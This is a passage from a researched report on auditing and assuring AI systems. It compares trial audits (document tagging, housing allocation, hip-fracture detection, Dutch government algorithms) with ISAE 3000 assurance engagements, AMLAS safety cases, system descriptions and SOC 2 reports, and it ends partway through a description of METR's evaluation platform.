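The maturity matrix has 41 subcategories. The assessor rates each one separately for process and outcomes, giving 82 ratings in all. The four levels are "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading". For organisational feasibility, for example, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. For any rating below "industry-leading", the assessor recommends whatever the next level requires.

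A stage gets the lowest grade, 1, if the assessor lacks the access to rate any subcategory. It gets 2 if any rating is lagging, 3 if the worst rating is basic, and 4 only if every rating is intermediate or better. The whole system gets the grade of its worst stage. A company therefore can't make up for poor monitoring with excellent data management, or improve its grade by withholding documents. But a system with one lagging rating gets the same grade as a system with forty.

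The criteria also have less authority than the New York hiring audit criteria, which come from a law. Kim and colleagues based theirs on earlier research and their own experience building AI systems, so a company could reasonably dispute what counts as "industry-leading".

The report template, *AI Assurance Report*, has spaces for the system's name, the date, the people interviewed and the artifacts reviewed, but no section for describing the system. A reader could learn that a hospital's triage tool received a grade of 3 without learning what the tool decides or which of its components the assessor examined.

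### Two pilots

Two of the researchers tried the framework at a private company and a public agency, each with more than 1,000 employees.

The company had built a tool to tag business documents with standard labels, but had abandoned it by the time of the pilot. The researchers interviewed four employees who had worked on the project as leader, designer, developers and deployer. According to the leader, the business had wanted "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", and it went ahead despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the employees who were supposed to use the tool, and the designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The intended users disliked the tool when they tested it, and the company never deployed it.

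The public agency was still testing its system, meant to improve how it allocates housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people: three who had each helped design, develop and deploy the system, one leader and three end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about how the system affected people in need of housing, but had no way to get it.

Each interview lasted one to two hours. If everyone gave one interview, the researchers spent 4 to 8 hours interviewing people about the tagging tool and 7 to 14 hours on the housing system. Kim and colleagues don't report how long the rest of the work took, so a company could not use the pilots to estimate the cost of a full assessment.

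Kim and colleagues left out two important parts of their own procedure. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one end-user doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions. They also collected no data, performance results or documentation. The pilots therefore tested the interviews much more than the framework's method for judging outcomes. Neither system's grades were published, but under the framework's rules both would apparently have received a 1 for inadequate access.

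### What six experts doubted

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at a car company and one was a director of a non-profit. Each heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework and then discussed it.

Most of the experts considered the framework comprehensive and easy to learn, partly because it resembled the internal governance of well-run companies. They liked that it covered both process and outcomes. But they had several doubts:

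- **Willingness:** one of the lawyers couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to a third-party assessment, since internal teams often know the business and the system better.
- **Consistency:** assessors with different skills might judge the same evidence differently, and the resulting errors could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system.
- **Fit:** one expert found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI. Three wanted changes for companies that build products on somebody else's model, such as an additional role for the people who integrate it.
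- **Cost:** the process takes time and money, and is hard to scale.

Several experts suggested industry-specific versions, which might make companies more willing to take part and make the criteria more precise. But a bank's grade would be harder to compare with a hospital's.

The experts judged the framework from a short presentation and did not use it. Their doubts about whether companies would agree to an assessment are more informative than their predictions that it would be easy to carry out, because they know their employers well.

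### What the pilots cannot show

The pilots are evidence that outsiders can learn about serious problems by interviewing staff, but weak evidence that they need this framework to do so. The company already knew that its tagging tool had failed, and there was no comparison group in which assessors simply asked people what had gone wrong. The researchers also used the interviews about the tagging tool to design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same tool. The housing system was a fairer test because the researchers had revised the questions before that pilot began.

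Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. To measure effectiveness properly, they would want a randomised study that follows organisations over time, helps them carry out the recommendations and checks whether their systems improve. They also acknowledge that both pilots assessed existing systems retrospectively, although they want systems assessed throughout development.

They nevertheless conclude that an organisation with limited resources may gain most from an assessment at the start, when it decides what to build. They argue that an early assessment of the tagging tool would have made its failure less costly. This is plausible, since an assessor could have asked the intended users whether they wanted the tool. But a company determined to show it was doing something with AI might have ignored the answer.

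### The medical algorithmic audit

Older trials looked more closely at how systems behave. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted SMACTR for healthcare, with a procedure for users as well as developers. A developer can retrain a faulty model, but a hospital that buys one can usually change only how it uses the model, for instance by adding human checks, excluding some patients or withdrawing it.

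At the scoping stage, statements of intended use and intended impact replace the company's AI principles. The first describes what the system does, for which patients and at what point in their care. The second describes the improvement the hospital expects, such as faster surgery. The auditors then map the AI system and the medical task around it, and use FMEA to rank the risks. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the risk priority number as a measure of safety or setting a threshold below which a risk is acceptable.

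In the testing stage, the auditors review individual errors, compare results for different subgroups and try to make the system fail. Liu and colleagues illustrate the value of comparing subgroups with a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain (a tube used to treat the condition) and 0.77 for patients who didn't. It had partly learned to recognise the drain, so it was worse at finding the patients who still needed treatment.

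*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to a model that detects hip fractures. It first compared the model with five radiologists on 400 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of which showed a fracture. The model scored 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969 on the same scale.

Next they ran the unchanged model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in the United States. It scored 0.980, which suggests that it could still distinguish fractured hips from healthy ones. But the threshold chosen in Adelaide, above which the model reported a fracture, no longer worked. The model caught only 75% of the fractures (30 of 40), down from 95.5%. The researchers concluded that Stanford couldn't safely use the model without resetting the threshold.

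The audit was the third part of the study. For the FMEA, the auditor scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. Occurrence scores ranged from at most once in six months (1) to several times a day (4). She left out detection because hospital staff couldn't easily notice most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same score.

The researchers then tested the model on groups defined by age, sex and type of fracture. It outscored the radiologists in every group except subtle fractures, of which there were only nine. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity.

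Finally, a radiologist looked at all ten of the model's errors on the 400 X-rays. Three came from a group of six patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. The error rate for this group was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. The model had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would probably have found obvious.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that six patients are too few to estimate an error rate. They wanted the audit to reveal possible problems for later studies to check. It did, but FMEA was only partly responsible, because the radiologist noticed the pattern by reviewing the errors one at a time. The threshold problem was found in the Stanford test, which a team could run without an audit.

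### AstraZeneca

Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi spent a year following an ethics-based audit at the drug company AstraZeneca and published their case study in 2023. An ethics-based audit compares an organisation's conduct with moral principles. This one examined how the company develops AI, so it was closer to a process audit than the hip-fracture study was.

Outside partners supplied training data and models to AstraZeneca. Davis and colleagues report that the audit considered how this dependence limited what the company and its auditors could check. An auditor can read AstraZeneca's policy on training data and interview the staff responsible, but may still be unable to find out how a partner collected the data. The company would need to negotiate that access for auditors when it signs the contract with the partner.

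### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Dutch national audit office found similar problems with suppliers when it examined nine algorithms in use at government bodies. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the office developed one in 2021 in consultation with many public organisations. It also tested whether the requirements were useful, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* in the INTOSAI Journal, a magazine for national audit offices.

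In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. The auditors chose algorithms from different areas of government, considering their effects on people and businesses and the risk of irresponsible use.

| Organisation | What the algorithm helps with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Deciding whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
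| Judicial collection agency | Matching traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checking benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Awarding COVID-19 support to businesses | Inadequate IT controls |
| Tax authority's benefits department | Awarding housing benefit | Inadequate IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension applications | Inadequate IT controls |
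| Police | Forecasting where and when incidents are likely | Several failings, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checking whether a foreign national is already registered | Several failings, including unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assessing passport photographs | Several failings, including no independent check of the algorithm's accuracy |

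More automated systems did not always do worse. The driver testing office's system makes some decisions automatically and met every requirement, while the police system only produces forecasts and failed several. Many of the problems were unrelated to model quality. For example, six of the nine organisations didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data, so somebody could have altered or leaked the data without authorisation.

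Such problems can combine, as they did with the passport algorithm. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. It could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged photographs correctly, and the auditors warned that this could lead to discrimination. Testing the algorithm on photographs of people with different skin tones could show whether it discriminated, but the office would still need to agree with its supplier on who had to fix any discrimination found.

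### What the auditors had to work with

The trials also differed in how much information about the system was available at the start.

| Trial | Description at the start | What the auditors had to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Document-tagging tool | Employees' accounts, but no collected documents | Why the company built the tool and whom it consulted |
| Housing system | Employees' accounts, but no collected documents | The work of earlier development teams |
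| Hip-fracture model | Design documents for each component, data, earlier test results and the model itself | The patient's route through the hospital, and labels for fracture types and abnormal bones |
| Dutch algorithms | Uneven, with gaps in responsibilities and access records | An account of each algorithm's use, from an earlier analysis and several new sources |

None of the trials shows that a complete written description existed before the auditors arrived. The hip-fracture audit came closest, mainly because Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who carried it out, had also helped develop the model. An outside auditor might have struggled to obtain the same documents. She still had to add information about how doctors would use the model, because a description of the software alone would not show which patients a missed fracture might harm.

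The interviews in the two pilots were a less reliable source of facts about the systems. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and the leader of the tagging project had joined after the company decided to build the tool. One end-user said it felt "a little messy" to answer questions about work done long ago. A description written at the time would have helped, but it probably would not have recorded that managers wanted an AI project for show, which the researchers learned only by asking.

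The trials are too different to show how much a better description of the system improves an audit. The hip-fracture auditor had the most information and made the most specific technical finding, but she also knew the model well, had expert knowledge of X-rays and could run tests. A fairer comparison would have two similar teams audit the same system, with only one team given a description of it.

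### Whether anything changed

The pilots came too late to help the document-tagging project, and Kim and colleagues report no changes to the housing system. For the hip-fracture model, the auditor recommended monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed bones. If further tests confirmed the problem, the hospital could stop using the model for these patients. Liu and colleagues caution that excluding a group could leave it with worse care than everyone else. In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned to test the model next in a randomised trial with patients.

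The Dutch audit had the clearest political effect. The auditors sent the report to both houses of parliament, and the minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the problems. But the police and the migration service responded less favourably. In its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the audit office called their responses "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. The office could publish findings and make recommendations, but it depended on ministers to act.

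Withdrawing an algorithm is not always an improvement. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using a different algorithm, which assessed applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Later reports suggest that the Dutch government's wider problems continued. In July 2024 the country's privacy regulator warned that public bodies were still widely using "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated against people, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). That October, the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% appeared in its public register of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open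 to risk* (2024). These figures cover the whole government, so they don't show whether the six organisations that failed in 2022 had fixed their algorithms.

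## How do the audit stages correspond to an assurance engagement and a safety case?

The trial audits that researchers and public bodies ran on real systems produced quite different kinds of results, from published verdicts on the Dutch algorithms to a list of possible problems with the hip-fracture model. Accountants and safety engineers each have a standard form for the result and for much of the work that leads to it.

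### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants use ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. An engagement under this standard has five elements: three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

The responsible party answers for the subject matter, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. The practitioner can't be the responsible party or an intended user.

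Suppose the owner of the photo booths will buy the smile detector only if it works about equally well for everyone. The software consultancy tests it on photographs from the booths and states that no group's error rate is more than three percentage points above the lowest. An outside firm then checks the statement. The consultancy is the responsible party, the firm is the practitioner and the owner is the intended user. The detector's performance is the subject matter, and the three-point limit is the main criterion.

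The practitioner looks for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions that could reasonably influence the owner's decision. If the consultancy left out photographs taken in poor light, where the detector does worst on darker-skinned customers, its statement could be misleading even if every calculation was correct.

An FMEA team studies the risk that a product will fail and harm someone, while the practitioner mainly studies the risk that the statement about the product is wrong. So if the contract calls for a conclusion on the statement itself, a consultancy that correctly reports its detector's failure can receive a favourable conclusion, although the practitioner must add a paragraph drawing attention to the failure.

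Before accepting the work, the practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable, that the intended users can read them and that the evidence is likely to be available. The practitioner must refuse the engagement if the client's restrictions would make it impossible to reach any conclusion, unless a law requires the engagement.

At the end of the engagement, the practitioner can give an unmodified conclusion or one of three modified ones. A qualified conclusion is favourable "except for" a particular matter. An adverse conclusion means the statement is seriously wrong, and a disclaimer means the practitioner lacks the evidence to reach any conclusion. Under these rules, the New York audit firm that passed hiring tools even though demographic data was missing for most applicants would probably have had to give a qualified conclusion, issue a disclaimer or withdraw.

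### Limited and reasonable assurance

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the consultancy's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement.

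A practitioner giving reasonable assurance on the smile detector would study how the consultancy controls its test data, confirm that those controls exist, and perhaps rerun many of the tests. For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the engineers, compare the error rates with last year's, and check a smaller sample. But if one group's results looked odd, the practitioner would have to investigate further.

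The IAASB considers the level of assurance hard to quantify, so neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a percentage. Limited assurance ranges from slightly more than trivial to just below reasonable. The assurance report must therefore summarise the work done and, for limited assurance, warn readers that the level is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI.

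The criteria must be equally good for limited and reasonable assurance. A client can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence turned out to be too weak.

### Attestation and direct engagements

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter, and the practitioner checks the result, such as the consultancy's statement about its detector. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures it, for instance by choosing the photographs and counting the errors.

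These closely match what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification and direct assessment. Lam and colleagues worry about auditors who judge their own tests. The IAASB accepts that a practitioner in a direct engagement isn't independent of the resulting measurements, but it still allows such engagements because the practitioner remains independent of the company and the thing measured.

The practitioner must also collect evidence of similar quantity and quality in both kinds of engagement. In the IAASB's example, a practitioner who measures a company's greenhouse gas emissions directly must calibrate the monitoring devices, or test their calibration, as thoroughly as in an attestation engagement. By the same reasoning, a practitioner who builds a set of test photographs should check the labels before trusting the error rates.

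### Safety cases

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For example, the main claim might be that a car brakes in time for pedestrians, and the evidence might include tests on 10,000 photographs. The argument explains why those tests support the claim. If the photographs were taken in summer, this includes explaining why they are a good guide to winter roads, or why the car will drive only in summer.

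Safety cases spread largely in response to disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators set a goal, and the company decides how to meet it and argues that it has done so. This suits fast-changing technology because detailed rules soon become outdated.

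The evidence that safety cases work is limited. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive proof that they help. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review that followed the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Engineers follow it while they develop the component, and may return to earlier stages if they find a problem:

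1. **Safety assurance scoping:** the engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must help to meet.
2. **Safety requirements:** they turn these into measurable targets. "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become a limit on the size of the box that the model draws around each person.
3. **Data management:** they specify what the data must be like and prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
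4. **Model learning:** they train several candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for their main decisions.
5. **Model verification:** people sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers haven't seen, or prove mathematically that it has certain properties.
6. **Model deployment:** the engineers install the model in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and arrange to monitor it.

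Each stage ends with a written argument that links its evidence to a claim. Together, these arguments form the component's safety case.

The first stage can't begin without four kinds of information:

- **The system's safety requirements**, which come from an earlier hazard analysis and should include how much risk is acceptable.
- **The operating environment.** For a cancer-screening system, this includes how far an independent clinician checks the output.
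- **The system**, including how the component connects to sensors and other parts.
- **The component**, including its role, inputs and outputs. The screening model's description would list the X-ray machines it can work with.

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. Habli and colleagues therefore treat AMLAS as one part of a larger argument that also covers the wider system and the ethical trade-offs of using it.

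### A safety case for emergency braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to a system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians on country roads. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people who hadn't designed it. When the car's radar detects an object on a collision course, a machine learning model uses the camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, the system brakes at full power.

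The team identified two hazards in a workshop. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake when nobody was there, which could be fatal too, and the driver could do almost nothing about it. The main safety requirement was therefore that the system should brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian was imminent.

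They translated this into targets for the model, which apply when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds:

- The model identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
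- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

A model could meet some of these targets and fail others. If it missed 7% of pedestrians and the misses were independent, it would miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences, while the fourth target allows only 1%. An audit that measured only the overall miss rate would not detect this failure.

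The completed safety case has 34 artifacts, including the system description, the three datasets, the model, the development log, the test results and the arguments that connect them. Some of the evidence comes from document reviews. For the requirements and the data specification, reviewers first looked for problems individually and then compared their lists. The team also used the overlap between the lists to estimate how much work remained, because if independent reviewers find mostly different problems, they have probably all missed many others.

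The reviewers worked for the same organisations as the people who wrote the safety case, so they weren't independent in the accountants' sense. The simulator was also a limitation, particularly for the images without pedestrians. Borg and colleagues warn against using the system in a real vehicle.

They took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it empirically. But their main safety requirement doesn't state an acceptable rate of deaths or injuries from which to derive such a target. A reader can trace each target to its evidence but can't tell how many pedestrians a real car would hit if it met every target.

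### Comparing the stages

SMACTR, ISAE 3000 and AMLAS divide the work differently, so the matches in the table are approximate.

| SMACTR | Assurance engagement | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Check the subject matter, criteria and access to evidence; agree the terms in writing | Hazard analysis of the whole system, done beforehand; stage 1 |
| Mapping | Understand the subject matter; identify where the statement about it could be wrong | System and component descriptions, supplied to stage 1; stage 2 |
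| Artifact collection | Inspect records; obtain written confirmation that the company has disclosed everything relevant | Data and development records from stages 3 and 4 |
| Testing | Observe, recalculate, repeat procedures and test controls | Tests or proofs in stage 5; tests of the full system in stage 6 |
| Reflection | Weigh the evidence and issue a written conclusion | Combine the arguments into a safety case; monitor the system in use |

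The audit stages match an assurance engagement and a safety case most closely in testing. Both an assurance practitioner and an engineer writing a safety case could use the results of SMACTR's adversarial tests. AMLAS is stricter about coverage, because every safety requirement for the model needs at least one test or proof. SMACTR auditors start with the failures they ranked highest and may never test for the others.

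The records also match well, since both SMACTR's design history file and an assurance practitioner's file are meant for later readers. The practitioner's file must let an experienced colleague with no connection to the engagement understand the work and the reasons for the conclusion. Firms ordinarily keep assurance files for at least five years.

ISAE 3000 and AMLAS are clearer than SMACTR about what to do when new evidence contradicts an earlier assumption. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance must revise the risk assessment and change the planned tests, while an AMLAS team may have to rewrite the requirements.

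### What SMACTR lacks as assurance

SMACTR auditors judge a product by the company's own principles. The IAASB's framework doesn't necessarily rule this out, since it gives an internal code of conduct as an example of less formal criteria. But the principle "avoid unfair bias" would fail the reliability test, because two practitioners could apply it to the same smile detector and reach opposite conclusions. It could also fail the completeness test if it left out something that matters to the people relying on the report.

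A company could fix part of this by turning each principle into a measurable limit at the scoping stage, before anyone sees the test results, but it would still be choosing the standard for its own product. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users to acknowledge that such tailor-made criteria suit their purposes. The photo booth's owner could acknowledge this, but probably no one would ask the customers.

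SMACTR auditors work for the company they audit, which is a harder problem to fix. They couldn't present their work as an ISAE 3000 report, because that standard requires professional independence. The accountants' code of ethics also treats self-review as a threat to objectivity, and SMACTR auditors may write missing documents that they then use as evidence. They also help write the mitigation plan.

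An outside practitioner can still use the internal team's work, but would first have to assess the team's competence, objectivity and methods. For instance, the practitioner might accept the team's interview notes but repeat the most important tests.

SMACTR's summary report also gives no level of confidence. Auditors might rate a risk as low after two weeks of interviews or six months of testing, and managers would have to read the underlying file to find out which. An assurance report must state the level of assurance and summarise the work behind it.

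Finally, SMACTR doesn't specify how long its findings remain valid. An assurance report gives the date or period it covers, but not how long its conclusions will hold. The practitioner draws no conclusion about whether a process will keep working, and has no duty to check further after the report's date. If the consultancy retrained its smile detector a month later, readers would at least know that the report covered the earlier version.

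AMLAS goes further by requiring engineers to monitor the assumptions behind the safety case. For example, if they assumed a car's pedestrian detector would work only in daylight, the car could measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk.

### What an assurance engagement can miss

An assurance practitioner mainly checks whether a statement satisfies the criteria, so harms the criteria leave out can go unnoticed. In the photo booth example, the smile detector could satisfy the three-point limit and receive an unmodified conclusion with reasonable assurance, even though autistic customers who don't smile for photographs would be unable to use the booth. SMACTR auditors would be more likely to notice this problem, because they consider who might be affected before they choose tests.

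ISAE 3000 offers some protection against selective scoping. Under the standard, complete criteria include every relevant factor that could reasonably be expected to affect the intended users' decisions. If the engagement covers only part of a larger subject, the practitioner may also consider whether the company is leaving out more important parts with worse results. A practitioner could therefore object if the consultancy wanted a report on its "responsible AI products" that covered the photo booth but not the child-abuse screening tool.

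But these protections depend on who counts as an intended user. When a report has many possible readers with different interests, the IAASB allows the practitioner to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. The practitioner then judges what is material by the needs those users share. A problem that affects a few customers might not change the owner's decision to buy the detector, and so might not be material.

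AMLAS has a similar weakness, because it takes the system's hazards from an earlier analysis. Engineers following it are meant to look for new ways the model's outputs could be dangerous and report them to the people responsible for the wider system. But AMLAS deals with safety, and a booth that ignores unsmiling customers isn't unsafe in the usual sense.

### Does AI assurance need only new criteria?

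*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that ISAE 3000 already settles most questions about who should give assurance, how independent they must be and what their reports should contain. On this view, people who design new assurance procedures for AI are wasting time they could spend on criteria and technical methods.

Brown's main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to assess how the platforms' algorithms behaved. There were hardly any established criteria for this, so each firm had to develop its own.

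This is good evidence that auditors can use ISAE 3000 for algorithms, but weaker evidence that they lack only criteria. The firms did best on questions that resembled their ordinary work. Brown also has an interest in the answer because he founded BABL AI, which audits AI systems under ISAE 3000 and lobbied the Commission to adopt this approach.

Brown himself identifies two other gaps, one of which is that few people are skilled in both assurance and AI. ISAE 3000 partly addresses this by letting practitioners use external experts, but the practitioner must understand enough of the expert's field to judge the work and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) cover the use of external experts in engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

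The other gap is guidance on systems whose outputs vary from one run to the next. Suppose a company states that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one answer in 1,000. A practitioner who checked 300 random answers and found no dangerous ones couldn't rule out a rate of about 1%. To support the company's statement with 95% confidence, the practitioner would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones.

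Auditors can use ordinary statistics to set the sample size, which supports Brown's view that the existing framework is adequate. They need other grounds for choosing which questions to put to the chatbot, because a sample of typical questions might contain none from people in a medical emergency. The result would also apply only to the version tested.

The opposing view is that AI assurance also needs procedures for discovering harms and for following a system as it changes, because a fixed list of criteria, however good, would do neither. Kim et al. and Brundage et al., for instance, want assurance to continue while a system is in use.

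Brown could reply that new criteria can require both. Lam and colleagues' criteria for hiring tools already require a risk assessment that identifies the relevant risks of bias. Another criterion could require the company to monitor its system and reassess it after every major change. The practitioner would then report on whether the company did this over the past year, which is a familiar kind of assurance engagement.

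The reply works better for monitoring than for discovery. A practitioner can confirm from records that a company checked its chatbot every week. But to decide whether the company's list of risks is good enough, the practitioner must look for risks that aren't on it, using methods such as STPA or the impact assessment in SMACTR. ISAE 3000 allows this work but doesn't explain how to do it. Brown's claim is therefore mostly right about the form of an assurance engagement, but too optimistic if it means practitioners can keep their usual methods of investigation.

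A company could also combine the two traditions by writing a safety case and hiring a practitioner to give assurance on it. The practitioner would supply the independence that the emergency-braking case lacked, and the safety case would give readers a fuller argument than an assurance report has to contain. The IAASB lists the fitness for purpose of a software package among the possible subjects of an engagement, so its framework seems to allow this. The practitioner would need criteria for a good safety case and would have to establish exactly which system the case covered.

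## Why start from a system description, and what should it contain?

A system description is a written account of a system's purpose, components, boundaries and use. SMACTR auditors assemble one gradually from several documents. Engineers who follow AMLAS need descriptions of the system, its machine-learning component and their operating environment before they begin. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.

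The main reason to begin an audit with a system description is to agree on the system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings. Without that agreement, an auditor can test only the model, get a good result and report that the whole system works.

### Testing the model, reporting on the system

Davis and colleagues found examples of this mistake in their review of AI audits. They started with 4,259 documents and removed duplicates and retracted papers. Three reviewers then screened the remaining titles and abstracts and discussed any disagreements. They kept the 58 documents that proposed, carried out or reviewed an audit of an AI system and looked at how the system's parts interact with each other, with other systems or with their surroundings.

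Although all 58 looked beyond the model, only 48.3% explicitly covered how users interact with the system, and 51.7% covered its deployment. Many treated a measure of the model's accuracy as a measure of the system's performance. One example is an audit by DeGrave and others of AI systems that classify possible melanomas (a type of skin cancer). Davis and colleagues point out that it measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity (the share of melanomas a model catches).

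Those measurements may be sound, but if people use such a model through a phone app, an auditor of the system would also need to know whether users can take a clear enough photograph and whether they see a doctor after a warning.

The melanoma audit is consistent with the survey mentioned earlier, which found far more responsible-AI measures for models than for full systems. The survey counted available measures, not how often auditors use them, but an auditor who wants a ready-made measure is much more likely to find one for a model than for a full system.

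Davis and colleagues identify three places where parts that work well separately can fail together, which they call integration sites. They give a hospital example of each:

- Between the components of one system: software sends patients' records to a diagnostic model and introduces formatting errors that change the model's output.
- Between a system and its surroundings: doctors have to fit a diagnostic system's recommendations into the way they triage patients.
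- Between AI systems: a commercial language model summarises patients' records, and another model uses the summaries to predict clinical risk.

A failure between AI systems can easily go unnoticed when two organisations are involved. The language model's supplier could test whether the summaries are accurate, and the hospital could test the risk model on complete records. Neither test would detect that the summaries tend to omit the detail the risk model depends on most. Davis and colleagues report that model providers and the companies that integrate their models rarely worked together on an audit.

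Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that auditors should define the boundary of the system before testing it. Otherwise, if a test finds no problem, nobody can tell how much of the system it covered. They discuss AI assistants built into phones and computers. A developer may be able to show that a meeting assistant's model runs entirely on the user's device, but the assistant could still combine the user's calendar with private emails, store what it infers and later reveal it in a message.

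Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, applied their method to four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft. They used public documents and did not test the products, so although they argue well for defining the boundary first, they have no evidence that auditors who do so find more problems.

### What model cards, datasheets and system cards leave out

The model card and datasheet for the hospital's risk model, like those for the photo booth, could both be correct and still leave out much of the system. For example, they might omit that the model now gets its input from another company's language model.

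The term "system card" has more than one meaning, though it sounds closer to what an auditor needs. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), one of the 58 papers Davis and colleagues reviewed, proposes system cards for AI used in public policy decisions. It treats the system as a whole because a system's characteristics may differ from those of its parts added together.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish system cards when they release new models. These mostly cover the model's capabilities and the developer's safety tests and safeguards. They can be informative, but a developer can't describe the guidelines, screens and staffing of a hospital that later buys access to the model. The hospital could cover these in its own description and attach the developer's system card.

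### How a SOC 2 report works

Accountants already audit system descriptions. Companies that store or process other firms' data often commission a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the controls that protect the data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established the SOC family of reports in 2011.

The company's management describes its system and asserts that the description meets the AICPA's description criteria. The accountant then gives an opinion on both the description and the controls. The AICPA's separate trust services criteria cover what the controls should achieve for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period.

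The audit firm Linford & Co summarises the nine description criteria. Management has to describe:

1. the services it provides
2. its main commitments to customers, and what the system must do to meet them
3. the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data
4. significant incidents
5. the trust services criteria that apply, and the controls that meet them
6. any controls that customers must operate themselves
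7. any controls that subcontractors must operate
8. any criteria that don't apply, and why
9. significant changes during the period, for a Type 2 report

The criteria about customers and subcontractors would be especially useful for AI, because a product may depend on one company's model and another company's staff. Management can deal with a subcontractor in two ways. Under the inclusive method, it describes the subcontractor's controls and the accountant tests them too. Under the carve-out method, it states only what kinds of controls it assumes the subcontractor has, and the accountant doesn't examine them.

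### METR's evaluation platform

METR is a non-profit that assesses whether AI models could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously. Its partners sometimes give it confidential information, including about unreleased models, so they have good reason to ask how it protects their data. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* covers the platform it runs its evaluations on. It is a Type 1 report on the security controls as of 1 August 2025, and the audit firm Insight Assurance signed it on 16 December.

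METR's management starts by listing what the platform contains, including the machines that run the evaluations, the stored results, a web viewer and a service that passes requests to AI models. It excludes developers' test environments. It then describes five kinds of components:

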